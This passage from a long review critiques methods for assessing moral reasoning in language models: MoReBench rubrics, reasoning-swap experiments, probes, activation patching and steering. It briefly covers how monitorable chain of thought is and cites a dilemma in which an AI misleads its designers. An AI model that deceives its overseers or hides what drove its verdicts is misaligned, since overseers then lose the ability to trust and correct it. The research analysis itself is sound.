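The study's more relevant result compares reasons with choices. Across all the models, the two were fairly strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, chiefly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave higher-stage reasons for choices that the researchers assigned to stage 3 or 4, a mismatch they call moral decoupling. Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, however, and a choice alone rarely belongs to a particular stage. Heinz might leave the drug on the shelf because he fears prison or because he respects the pharmacist's rights. The scoring may therefore account for part of the mismatch. The study also didn't change the reasoning to see whether the choices changed with it, so it can't show whether the reasons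 produced the choices.

### Grading the reasoning itself

Good reasoning, like a plausible explanation, can be unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. If a model wrote "the user obviously wants a yes, so yes", that would be terrible moral reasoning, but it might be perfectly faithful.

The largest test of reasoning quality is *MoReBench* (2025). Its 1,000 dilemmas cover both advice to people and decisions an AI system must make by itself. For these dilemmas, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging the reasoning, each weighted from −3 to +3. In one scenario, an AI system could help more people in crisis if it misled its designers. One criterion, weighted +3, is that the reasoning considers the system's obligations to the patients who will rely on it. The reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Flash covered honesty towards the designers at length but left out the obligations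 to patients.

A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and agreed with the experts' marks about as well as another expert did. The score is the share of the total weight that the reasoning gets right:

score = 100 × weight of criteria satisfied / weight of all criteria

Scoring adds up the criteria's points without their minus signs, and a negative criterion counts as satisfied when the reasoning avoids the fault. Suppose the doctor's dilemma had three criteria: +3 for considering the partner's safety, +2 for considering future patients, and −3 for telling the doctor to hand over the whole medical file. Reasoning that considers the partner's safety, forgets future patients and doesn't tell the doctor to hand over the whole file would score 6 out of 8, or 75 out of 100.

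| Model | Reasoning text | Final answer | Length of reasoning (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 69.8 | 77.6 | 3,164 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.5 | 72.9 | 2,228 |
| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 73.2 | 3,895 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.9 | 65.5 | 1,272 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.1 | 74.3 | 2,705 |

On average, the models met 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice. They were weakest at explaining how competing considerations bear on each other, where they met 47.9%. Scores were almost unrelated to skill in mathematics or programming. Because longer texts can satisfy more criteria, *MoReBench* also reports scores per 1,000 characters. On that measure, Claude Opus 4.1 rises to 40.0 and GPT-5 falls to 15.7.

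The gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro may come from an incomplete summary rather than careless reasoning. Companies that keep their models closed tend to release a generated summary of the reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, so a low score may mean only that the summary left things out. Outsiders who want to test the faithfulness of these models have to start from that summary.

Zhu and Lazar think the scores underrate the models. They asked models to write criteria, as the philosophers had done, and then checked how much of the human lists the models' lists covered. Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89.0% of the human criteria, compared with 70.9% for its ordinary answers. Considerations found only in the models' lists outnumbered those found only in the human lists by at least two to one. Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the human rubrics broke MoReBench's generality requirement, and rewriting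 those rubrics raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

Zhu and Lazar are right that leaving a consideration out of an answer doesn't show ignorance of it, since a good adviser leaves many things out. But on the new task Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, covered 86.2% of the considerations, more than the far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 83.6%. A test that ranks them that way mostly measures whether a model can list the usual considerations, which is easier than deciding between them. Zhu and Lazar also distinguish the two abilities. If even small models can list most of the considerations, then finding the right ones in a model's answer is very little evidence of which ones led it to advise the doctor to speak.

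### Swapping the reasoning in a dilemma

An appendix to *MoReBench* applies something like Lanham's method to moral choices. Experts had written good arguments for both possible actions in each of 30 dilemmas. The researchers recorded a model's choice, replaced its reasoning with an expert's argument, and asked it to choose again.

GPT-OSS-120B changed its choice 2.0% of the time when the new argument favoured the action it had already chosen, and 80.7% of the time when the argument favoured the other action. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 9.6% and 92.3%. A third model had similar results, but the paper's text and table disagree about which model it was. So in these dilemmas, the verdict was not fixed before the reasoning began, and someone who controls the reasoning can largely control the choice.

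The researchers conclude that chain of thought is probably faithful in moral settings, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The inserted arguments each defended one action, and a model may simply adopt the stated conclusion regardless of the reasons given. Cutting each argument off just before it takes a side would help show whether the model follows the reasons or only the conclusion. The swap also doesn't explain why the model's own text argued for one side in the first place, and a remark about an ethics board would have its effect at that stage. As further evidence, the researchers report that models with better reasoning texts tend to write better final answers, after correcting for length. The correlation across 14 models is moderate (0.47) and not statistically significant, and a model could write both texts well without one depending on the other.

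If a model's written reasoning influences its verdict, instability in that reasoning matters. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories* reports that the dominant ethical framework changed from one reasoning step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, and links these shifts to activations. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that explicit deliberation made moral verdicts only slightly more stable. To find out why, the researchers searched the reasoning of three models on 1,200 scenarios for signs of checking, such as comparing the conclusion with the stated facts or trying another interpretation.

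### Reading the reasoning in 2026

Many safety researchers now ask for reasoning text to be monitorable rather than fully faithful, meaning that someone who reads it can detect the behaviour they are worried about. Young cites work by Meek and colleagues showing that a model can look faithful and still be hard to monitor because its text omits key factors. Young also cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that unfaithful text can still be very useful to a monitor.

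In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, had become less monitorable. Other developers' models may not follow the same trend. The newer of the two DeepSeek models had a much higher rate of acknowledgement in Young's test than the older one had in the study by Chen and colleagues, though different graders scored them. But the earlier experiments give two reasons to expect monitorability to decline as models improve. A more capable model needs written steps for fewer problems, and training that rewards only the final answer does not reward the model for mentioning what produced that answer.

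One response is to make the written steps produce the answer. Lyu and colleagues did this by having a model translate a question into a program, which they then ran. The translation remains open to doubt, as it does in formal engines that use language models as translators, and it is hard to see what program would capture a dispute over a friend's broken promise. A milder measure is to have the model split a question into smaller ones and answer those first. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that this made reasoning more faithful. MoralCoT had already split questions this way for other reasons.

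Even without such measures, the text is worth reading because it is in plain language, is easy to collect where the developer releases it, and has a large effect on the answer on hard problems and at least some dilemmas. It can reveal a likely influence on the verdict, but it can't rule one out. For example, if the reasoning about the doctor contains the sentence "the user is on the ethics board and seems to want a no", the reader has found a likely influence that has nothing to do with the patient or his former partner. But the user's remark may still have decided the verdict even if the reasoning contains only a thoughtful passage about trust.

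## Reading moral concepts from activations

A model's written reasoning can omit the factors that determined its verdict. Researchers with access to the model's parameters can also check whether its activations differ systematically between, for instance, harmful and harmless acts. Early work of this kind, around 2019, represented each sentence as a single vector.

### The Moral Choice Machine

The Moral Choice Machine scores an action by whether a question about it lies closer to a "yes" answer or a "no" answer. Schramowski and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2019, with Sophie Jentzsch as lead author, and expanded it into a journal article the following year. A neural network first turns each sentence into a vector, placing sentences with similar meanings near each other. The program then compares vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the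 same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

score = cos(question, "yes" answer) − cos(question, "no" answer)

Suppose each vector had only two numbers:

"Yes, you should" = (1, 0)
"No, you should not" = (0, 1)
"Should I kill people?" = (0.6, 0.8)
"Should I kill time?" = (0.8, 0.6)

These vectors all have length 1, so the cosine between two of them is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. "Killing people" scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and "killing time" scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

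The wording of a single question could skew the result, so the program puts each action into ten question templates and averages the scores. The templates listed in *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019) include "Is it okay to…?", "Is it recommended to…?" and "Is it polite to…?". An act can be permissible but rude, so the average mixes morality with manners and prudence.

Schramowski and colleagues found that the scores depended on context. Killing living beings was objectionable but killing time was fine, and helping was good unless the person was a thief. Eating was good but eating dirt was not, although that is unwise rather than wrong. The scores also depended on the texts from which the vectors were derived. In *The moral machine* (2020), a post on the publisher Frontiers' blog, co-author Cigdem Turan reports that going to work and to school had become more positive in news from 2008–09.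 The method therefore measures how actions are described in a body of text, and no system is making a moral decision.

### The moral direction

Schramowski and colleagues later dropped the answers and looked for a single direction in BERT's sentence vectors that separates good actions from bad ones. They began with 64 verbs, some positive ("thank", "comfort"), some negative ("murder", "slander") and some neutral ("go", "talk"). They put each verb into the ten questions, averaged the resulting vectors, and applied principal component analysis. This technique finds the direction m along which a set of vectors varies most. It uses no moral labels, but if the verbs differ mainly in how acceptable they are, m will reflect that. The score of any phrase with vector u is then its position along m:

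score = u · m = u₁m₁ + u₂m₂ + …

To test the scores, the researchers asked 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 online participants from ten countries to answer yes-or-no questions such as "Should I steal money?". BERT's scores correlated with the answers at 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online group. In the table, −1 is the most negative score and 1 the most positive.

| Action | BERT | Students | Online participants |
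|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting my friend | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Having a gun | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

BERT gives eating meat almost the same score as cannibalism. Adding self-defence as a reason for having a gun lowers BERT's score, but it made the online participants more favourable. This is possibly because the score responds partly to words that occur in violent or unpleasant contexts, whatever their role in the sentence. The researchers also report that BERT sometimes handles negation poorly, which is a serious weakness in a method for telling "I helped her" from "I did not help her".

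The direction depends on the verbs used to compute it. When the researchers repeated the analysis with three random sets of common verbs, the correlations with the students' answers were 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. They had chosen the original verbs with the help of the Moral Choice Machine, so those verbs already differed morally. But a new set of clearly good and clearly bad verbs produced almost the same direction (a correlation of 0.92 with the original). BERT's vectors contain a stable difference between the two kinds of verb, but this analysis reliably finds it only when the input verbs differ morally.

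Without any training on ETHICS, BERT's direction identified the more acceptable of two statements in 84% of 966 pairs from that dataset. The researchers also used it to filter the output of GPT-2, an older text generator, by removing candidate words that would push the phrase below a threshold along the direction. With prompts that invited toxic text, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 71% to 31%. Because the filter worked from outside GPT-2, the result shows that people can use BERT's direction to sort text, but not that either model uses such a direction itself.

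### Difference in means and linear probes

Later studies mostly read the residual stream at a chosen layer, often at the last token of a text. If researchers have labelled examples, they don't need to hope that morality is the largest difference among them. They can subtract the average activation of one group from that of the other:

v = average of group A − average of group B

This is the difference-in-means direction, v. They rescale v to length 1 and score a new text with activation h by its projection, v · h.

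A linear probe uses the same labels differently. It gives each number in the activation a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

P(group A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels, while the language model itself stays unchanged.

Imagine a layer with only two numbers per token, and four stories about acts that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

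| Story | Activation | Projection on v | Probe's probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, first | (4, 3) | 4 | 88% |
| Harmful, second | (2, 1) | 2 | 88% |
| Harmless, first | (2, 3) | 2 | 12% |
| Harmless, second | (0, 1) | 0 | 12% |

The harmful stories average (3, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 2). The difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) after rescaling, so each story's projection is its first number. The projection tends to be higher for harmful stories, but one story from each group has a projection of 2. A probe with w = (2, −2) and b = 0 classifies all four stories correctly. Something unrelated to harm, perhaps the length of the story, raises both numbers, and the probe cancels it by subtracting the second from the first.

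The probe classifies better, but its weights are harder to interpret. They make the second number look as important as the first, although the second number has the same average in both groups. A probe's weights are those that best predict a label, so they may not match how the activations change when a story becomes more harmful.

Both methods pick up whatever separates the two groups, which in data like Moral Stories can include the mood of the ending. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* contrasts stories about one moral foundation with either stories about the others or breaches of non-moral conventions, and the choice of comparison group can also change the direction found for that foundation.

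A linear probe can also miss information that the activations contain. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 if someone promised to attend a wedding and 0 if she promised to stay away, and the second is 1 if she went and 0 if she didn't. She broke her promise in the cases (1, 0) and (0, 1), and kept it in (1, 1) and (0, 0). Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference in means is zero, and no weighted sum can separate them. A more complex probe could separate them, but the probe, rather than the model, might then be computing whether she broke her promise. Researchers often prefer linear probes for this reason.

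### Ethical frameworks in the steps of an argument

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Fan Huang, Haewoon Kwak and Jisun An examined which ethical framework models rely on at each step of their written reasoning about moral questions. They also tested whether a probe can read that framework from the activations.

GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each answered 1,200 questions, with 400 each from Moral Stories, ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101. The prompt required them to identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and then form a judgement. It avoided words such as "duties" and "consequences" that might suggest a framework.

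Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then scored each step by dividing 100 points among deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, contractualism and contractarianism. The last two derive morality from agreement. Contractualism forbids acts whose underlying principle somebody could reasonably reject, while contractarianism requires the rules that self-interested people would accept in a bargain. The framework with the most points counts as dominant for that step.

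The dominant framework changed from one step to the next in 57.7% of cases for GPT-5, 56.7% for Llama and 55.4% for Qwen. Only 16.4% to 17.8% of the reasoning texts kept the same dominant framework throughout.

However, a change in the dominant framework can depend on a single point. In one case, GPT-5 considered whether a woman deserved a bonus after proving that a mistake was not her fault. The scorer gave the third step 33 points for deontology, 34 for utilitarianism and 33 for virtue ethics, then put virtue ethics ahead in the fourth. Across all steps, the dominant framework averaged 36 points, and it received more than half the points in only 8.1% of them.

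The prompt may also have caused some of the switching, since it sets a different task at each step.

| Step | GPT-5 | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Issue | Deontology (27.3) | Virtue ethics (24.5) | Deontology (23.9) |
| 2. Intentions and context | Deontology (23.5) | Virtue ethics (27.4) | Virtue ethics (26.4) |
| 3. Perspectives | Utilitarianism (28.2) | Utilitarianism (28.4) | Utilitarianism (28.7) |
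| 4. Judgement | Deontology (28.2) | Virtue ethics (25.1) | Utilitarianism (24.6) |

The table shows the framework with the highest average points at each step. For all three models, this becomes utilitarianism at the third step. Huang, Kwak and An acknowledge that asking for multiple perspectives may encourage a model to weigh costs and benefits. The question about intentions could similarly favour virtue ethics.

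Contractarianism never dominated all four steps of any text. But when the researchers told the models to reason only in contractarian terms, it was the leading framework in 94.2% of responses. Its absence therefore reflects how the models write by default rather than an inability to use it.

### Whether mixing frameworks helps

Huang, Kwak and An tested whether a model reasons better when it sticks to one theory. They gave six OpenAI models 100 scenarios and independently varied whether the model had to reason in steps and whether it had to use one prescribed framework. In the prescribed conditions, each model answered every scenario once under each of the five frameworks, and the researchers averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the datasets' labels.

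| | Free choice of framework | One prescribed framework |
|---|---|---|
| Structured steps | 60.8 | 53.4 |
| Free-form answer | 53.8 | 54.0 |

Structured steps raised accuracy by 7 points when the models could choose their frameworks, but had no effect when a framework was prescribed. The models followed the instruction, since the prescribed framework was dominant in about 96% of responses. The researchers conclude that models do best when they combine several ethical perspectives in an organised way.

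The experiment shows only that prescribing a framework hurts on average. That average includes theories that suit a question badly, such as contractarianism applied to whether somebody was being generous. A model that picked the most suitable theory for each question and kept to it might do as well as one that mixed them. In the main study, where models were free to switch, switching was not associated with better answers. Texts with one dominant framework led to correct answers 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for texts that switched at every step, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

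Switching between frameworks may matter more when someone tries to change the model's mind. The researchers took 20 texts that kept to one framework and 20 that switched, then challenged Llama and Qwen with claims about better consequences, supposed expert opinion, and emotional appeals. The models revised their judgement in 88.3% of cases after a text that had switched and in 68.3% after one that had not. The appeal to experts almost always worked in both groups, and most of the difference came from the claims about consequences (80% against 40%). The significance test treats the three results for each text as independent cases, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.015 suggests.

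### How far the automated scores can be trusted

All of these results except accuracy and the changes of mind depend on how GPT-OSS-120B divided its points. Three trained annotators scored a sample of the same steps, and their scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with the model's.

Cosine similarity is a lenient measure for lists of positive numbers, so the figure of 0.859 is less impressive than it sounds. If an annotator gave a step 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 points, a scorer that gave every framework 20 regardless of content would reach 0.845. The figure would be more informative beside the result for such an even split. The scorer's pattern of verdicts is better evidence that it responds to content. For all three models, questions from the deontology part of ETHICS most often ended with deontology dominant, and questions from the virtue part with virtue ethics dominant.

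Human annotators judged 94.4% of the switches they saw to be logically justified, but the automated scorer's average for justified switching was only 0.185 to 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even that average is inflated, because texts with no switches, about 17% of the total, automatically received a 1. The texts with switches must have averaged roughly 0.01 to 0.03, which means the scorer rated almost every switch as unjustified. Its scores are therefore not a reliable guide to whether a change of framework was reasonable.

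Huang, Kwak and An also combined the scores into a single measure of consistency and compared it with ratings of how coherent each text was. GPT-OSS-120B's ratings correlated with the measure at 0.96, but its prompt included the framework labels and an instruction to give lower ratings for switches between frameworks. The researchers say that this is not independent confirmation. Human readers, who saw no labels for the steps, gave consistent and inconsistent texts almost the same rating, about 81 out of 100. They may not notice changes of framework, or the rating form may have been too crude, since more than a third of the ratings were exactly 80.

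The automated scores can therefore support claims about which moral vocabulary tends to appear at which step, especially when averaged over thousands of steps. They are much weaker evidence that a particular text switched frameworks. They cannot establish that a model followed utilitarianism to reach its answer, because they are based only on the text.

### What the probes found

The researchers could examine activations only in Llama and Qwen, whose parameters are public. For each step, they recorded the residual stream at the last token, a vector of 8,192 numbers, at all 81 points they counted as layers. A probe then predicted the scorer's division of points:

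ŷ = softmax(Wh + b)

W contains a separate set of weights for each framework, and the softmax function converts the five results into shares that add up to 1. To measure the error, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scorer's shares y and the predicted shares ŷ:

error = Σ yₖ ln(yₖ / ŷₖ)

A perfect prediction has an error of 0. Predicting 20% for every framework when the scorer's shares are 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10% gives an error of 0.19.

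Llama's best probe was at layer 63, with an error of 0.123, and Qwen's was at layer 17, with an error of 0.137. A baseline that predicted the average shares for each step number, without using the activations, had errors of 0.159 for Llama and 0.165 for Qwen. The probes thus reduced the error by 22% for Llama and 17% for Qwen, a moderate gain.

Llama's best result came from a late layer, but 26 of its 81 layers did almost as well. In Qwen, the probes at 23 layers from layer 57 onwards failed to train, with errors as high as 11.77. The researchers blame the fitting procedure and exclude those layers, so it is unknown how well a working probe would have done there. These results don't establish that Llama handles ethical frameworks late and Qwen early.

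A probe trained on one model and tested on the other did worse than the baseline. Huang, Kwak and An take this as a sign that the representations are largely specific to each model. But separately trained networks can store the same information in different coordinates, so direct transfer could fail even if the two models organised frameworks similarly.

The timing of the measurement matters more, because the researchers recorded the activation after the model had written the step. If the step mentions "a duty to respect her wishes", the residual stream will carry traces of the word "duty", and a probe could predict a high score for deontology from that word alone. A probe might get the same information from another network that only read the finished text.

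### Steering with the same directions

The researchers also tried steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. They computed the direction from the difference in mean activations between texts that kept to one framework and texts that switched, then added it at the layers where the probes had worked best. They measured the gap in accuracy between scenarios where the model had originally kept to one framework and those where it had switched.

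| Model | Steering strength | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | +1.3 |
| | 4 | −4.1 |
| | 10 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | +2.8 |
| | 4 | +3.5 |
| | 5 | +4.0 |

Steering widened the gap in Qwen and removed or reversed it in Llama. The changes are small, and compression may explain part of them. The researchers point out that they ran the steered models in a compressed form to save memory, but ran the unsteered models at full precision.

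A second experiment tested 14 layers in each model without generating text. The researchers added the direction to stored activations and applied that layer's probe to the result. The largest reductions in switching were 6.7% at layer 6 in Llama and 8.9% at layer 1 in Qwen, far from the layers with the best probes. Because the rest of the network never ran, the experiment shows only how the probes respond to the change and gives no direct evidence of what either model would write. The researchers treat the figures as upper bounds and conclude that a layer where a probe identifies frameworks well is not necessarily a good place to influence them.

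### Readable information that a model may not use

A probe shows what an outsider can compute from the activations, while the later layers may compute something else. Suppose that just before the verdict on the doctor's dilemma, one number stands for the gravity of the threat and another for how much the reasoning has talked about duty. The last layer turns them into a score for "yes":

score = 2 × gravity + 0 × duty

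A probe on the second number could classify the text as deontological or not with perfect accuracy, but doubling that number or setting it to zero would not change the verdict.

Encoding moral concepts can help a language model predict the next word, since a paragraph about duties will probably continue with more words about duties. The duty signal could therefore shape the style of the model's explanation without affecting whether it answers yes or no. The residual stream also keeps what earlier layers have added unless a later layer cancels it. BERT was trained to fill in missing words, not to make moral judgments, yet its vectors separate "thank" from "murder", presumably because the two words appear in different contexts.

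The circuit that Goel and colleagues found in their small transformer was a mild case of this, since it was easy to read but switching it off made little difference. The study of reasoning steps doesn't rule out the same for ethical frameworks. Its steering results give accuracy only for whole groups of scenarios, so they don't show whether pushing Llama or Qwen towards utilitarianism would turn a particular "no" into a "yes".

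## Changing activations to find what causes a judgement

A probe can find an activation that correlates with talk of duty even when that activation doesn't affect the model's yes-or-no answer. To learn whether an activation affects the answer, a researcher has to change it while the model runs and see whether the answer changes. The two usual methods are activation patching, which replaces activations with ones from another run, and steering, which adds a chosen vector to them.

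### A worked example of patching

Patching needs two runs that end differently. Suppose a model reads two versions of the question about the doctor. In the clear version the patient means to hurt his former partner, and the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" is +2. In the vague version he only imagines hurting her, and the difference is −2. The researcher records what one attention head writes at the last token of the clear version. She then runs the vague version again, overwrites that head's output with the recorded value, and lets the later layers carry on as usual. If the result is +1, the patch has restored three-quarters of the difference:

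share restored = (patched − vague) / (clear − vague) = (1 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 0.75

Patching some other head might move the result only from −2 to −1.8, which restores 5%.

The researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, from the vague run into the clear one. If this lowers the result only from +2 to +1.5, then the head's output is enough to produce most of the change, but the model can largely do without it, probably because other heads supply the same information. Patching in only one direction can't distinguish whether the head's output is sufficient from whether it is necessary.

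The effect of changing an activation is easy to measure when the model gives a one-word verdict, but moral advice usually runs to paragraphs. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026) handles longer answers by comparing the likelihood of whole responses. In its example, a model answers "What is time?" in prose. The method sets one attention head to the value it would have had if the prompt had asked for verse, and measures how much more likely a complete answer in verse becomes.

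A patch can replace the output of one attention head, everything a layer adds to the residual stream, or the whole residual stream at some depth. Replacing more at once makes it harder to tell how any single part affects the judgement.

### The Knobe effect before and after fine-tuning

People tend to call a harmful side effect more intentional than a helpful one, even when the person responsible cared about neither. This is the Knobe effect, named after the philosopher Joshua Knobe. Raimondi and colleagues tested whether language models show it too. In one of their 80 scenarios, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally. Half the scenarios have harmful side effects and half helpful ones, and the gap between the two average ratings measures the effect. Each model rated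 every scenario 283 times, with some randomness in its choice of words.

| | Gap in base model | Fine-tuned: harmful | Fine-tuned: helpful | Gap in fine-tuned model | Smallest gap after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

For comparison, 22 people who rated 20 of the scenarios in an earlier study gave averages of 7.62 and 4.47, a gap of 3.15. Raimondi and colleagues rightly treat this as a rough reference point. Of the three models, only Gemma had a larger gap than the human sample. The other two had gaps about half the size of the human one, although Raimondi and colleagues write that their results fit other evidence that language models amplify human biases.

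Fine-tuning raised the gap in both small and large models, so model size doesn't explain the effect. The gap rose from about zero to 1.70 in a Llama model with one billion parameters, from about zero to 3.08 in a Gemma model with two billion, and from 0.39 to 6.07 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning induces the bias, and suggest that the base models may contain a weak version of it from human writing. But the base models may instead have been picking numbers with little connection to the story. They had learned only to continue text, and their average ratings were near the middle of the scale for both kinds of scenario. Ratings picked this way would show almost no gap between the two, whatever associations the models had learned. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught the models to use the scale, which made an existing asymmetry visible. Asking the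 base models to rate something obvious, such as whether a man who trips intended to fall, would help separate the two explanations.

### Whether the bias sits in one layer

To locate the bias, Raimondi and colleagues ran each scenario through the base model, took its residual stream at one layer, and fed that into the remaining layers of the fine-tuned model. They repeated this for every layer. In each model, at least one patch nearly eliminated the gap, and they conclude that the bias is located in a small set of middle-to-late layers.

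The experiment doesn't isolate a single layer. The residual stream at any depth contains everything the earlier layers have added, so replacing it also discards all the effects of their fine-tuning. For example, fine-tuning a three-layer model might teach the first and second layers each to add 1 point to the rating when the side effect is harmful, and leave the third unchanged.

| What the researcher replaces with base-model values | Remaining gap |
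|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| The whole stream after layer 1 | 1 |
| The whole stream after layer 2 | 0 |
| The whole stream after layer 3 | 0 |
| Only what layer 2 adds | 1 |

Patching the stream after layer 2 removes the entire gap, although layer 2 produced only half of it. Patching after layer 3 also removes the gap, although layer 3 did not contribute to the bias. At the last layer of a real model, this kind of patch leaves little of the fine-tuned model except the final step that turns activations into words, so a small gap is expected there. Replacing only what one layer adds would test that layer more fairly. A sudden fall in the gap from one layer to the next would also be informative.

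Each reported figure is also the smallest gap from any layer, and the researchers chose that layer using the same scenarios on which they measured the gap. Llama and Mistral each have 32 layers and Gemma has 42, so there were many chances for one patch to produce a gap near zero. Llama's smallest gap, 0.00, is lower than the 0.24 gap of the base model that supplied the activations.

Other evidence in the paper suggests that the bias does not arise late. In Llama, layer 11, about a third of the way through the model, was one of the layers where patching left only a small gap, although most of the fine-tuned layers were still in place. The average activations for harmful and helpful scenarios differ most in the middle and later layers of the fine-tuned models, but the residual stream generally grows with depth, as *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) points out. An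 early difference could therefore look larger later on without any later layer having caused it.

The patches suggest that the later layers depend on the earlier fine-tuned layers to produce the asymmetry. The earlier layers might supply information about blame, or the later layers might work badly with activations from a model they were not trained with. The study reports the gap after patching but not the ratings behind it, and a model that answered 5 to everything would also have a gap of zero.

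### What else the patch changed

Raimondi and colleagues gave the patched models four standard tests to check for damage. They report only minor losses of around 1%, but their results for the individual tests look worse. MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, and TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Base | Fine-tuned | Patched |
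|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 63.4 | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 59.5 | 53.4 | 59.3 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.7 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 45.1 | 54.1 | 53.4 |
| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 42.6 | 55.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 45.4 | 60.2 | 55.4 |

Mistral lost 9.8 points on TruthfulQA and Gemma lost 4.8. The 1% figure is for averages over all four tests. In Mistral's average, the patched model's gains of 5.9 points on MMLU and 3.3 on another test largely offset its TruthfulQA loss.

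That gain is also a concern, because the patch seems to have undone much of the fine-tuning along with the bias, as one would expect from replacing the whole stream. Fine-tuning had lowered Mistral's MMLU score, and the patch brought it back almost exactly to the base model's level. The MMLU scores of all three patched models moved about four-fifths or more of the way back to the base model's.

### How steering works

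Steering does not need a second run to copy from. The researcher picks a direction v, usually the average difference between two groups of activations, and adds a multiple of it at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at one position, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. In the earlier example of the doctor, adding 1 to the number for gravity would raise the score for "yes" by 2, while adding 1 to the number for duty would leave the score unchanged.

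The same α can be a small push in one model and a large one in another. If v has length 1 and α is 5, the push is a tenth of a residual stream of length 50 but a hundredth of one of length 500. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026), which steers models along a moral direction, therefore sets the strength as a share of the stream's typical length on neutral prompts. It applies the push at every position in the prompt, whereas *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* steers only at the final token.

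*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets out controls for such claims. The researcher has to choose the direction and settings on one set of examples and test them on another. The direction must make the target concept more likely relative to a rival concept, the rival's direction must make it less likely, and random directions of the same size must have neither effect. Large random pushes can change an answer just by disrupting the model.

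A direction that separates two groups well may still steer the model badly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied conflicting instructions about matters such as format and tense. The direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 on the study's measure of control and caused refusals and repetition. A direction averaged from several probes scored 0.530.

### Pushing a model towards permission

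Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, tried to change whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct treats an act as permissible. They wrote pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "Lying to save lives is morally…" and "Lying to save face is morally…". For each pair, they took the difference between the two activations at the last token and added it back while the model processed one of the sentences. They did this in ten layers at once, on the output of each layer's neurons. The effect is a change in the margin between words such as "acceptable" and words such as "wrong":

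Δ = margin with steering − margin without steering

They counted a success only if Δ went in the expected direction and exceeded 0.078. They took this threshold from neutral sentences about things like the weather, where 95% of the shifts were smaller. At the greatest strength tested, 1.2, steering succeeded in 57 of 284 pairs, or 20.1%.

This threshold is low, since a margin of 0.078 moves two equally likely words from a 50–50 split to only about 52–48. The neutral sentences used to set the threshold also received pushes of at most 1.0, while the best result came from a stronger push. At a strength of 1.0, where the comparison is fairer, only 3.5% of the moral pairs passed. By definition, about 5% of the neutral shifts exceed the threshold, though that figure counts shifts in both directions.

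Few verdicts changed. The model already leaned towards the permissive words in 253 cases before steering, and it did so in 278 afterwards.

Liga and Yu also steered only the five neurons per layer whose activations differed most within a pair, in two late layers. They report that the stance flipped in all 284 cases and flipped back when they reversed the push. However, the threshold for a flip was half as high, at 0.039, which is equivalent to a move from 50% to 51%. They had also tested each neuron beforehand with a small push and reversed its sign if the margin moved the wrong way. Almost any neuron has some slight effect on the margin, so this step would make many randomly chosen neurons look as if they pushed towards permission. Applying the same steps to random neurons would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen ones, and Liga and Yu list random and shuffled directions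 among their next steps.

The researchers also acknowledge that they chose the best steering strength on the same pairs they report. The 284 pairs come from lightly rewording a smaller set of contrasts, for example by replacing "morally" with "ethically", so there are fewer than 284 independent cases. Steering left all 852 outputs for neutral prompts unchanged, but those outputs come from a small pool of prompts used repeatedly, and steering this weak would be unlikely to stop a model from completing "The capital of France is".

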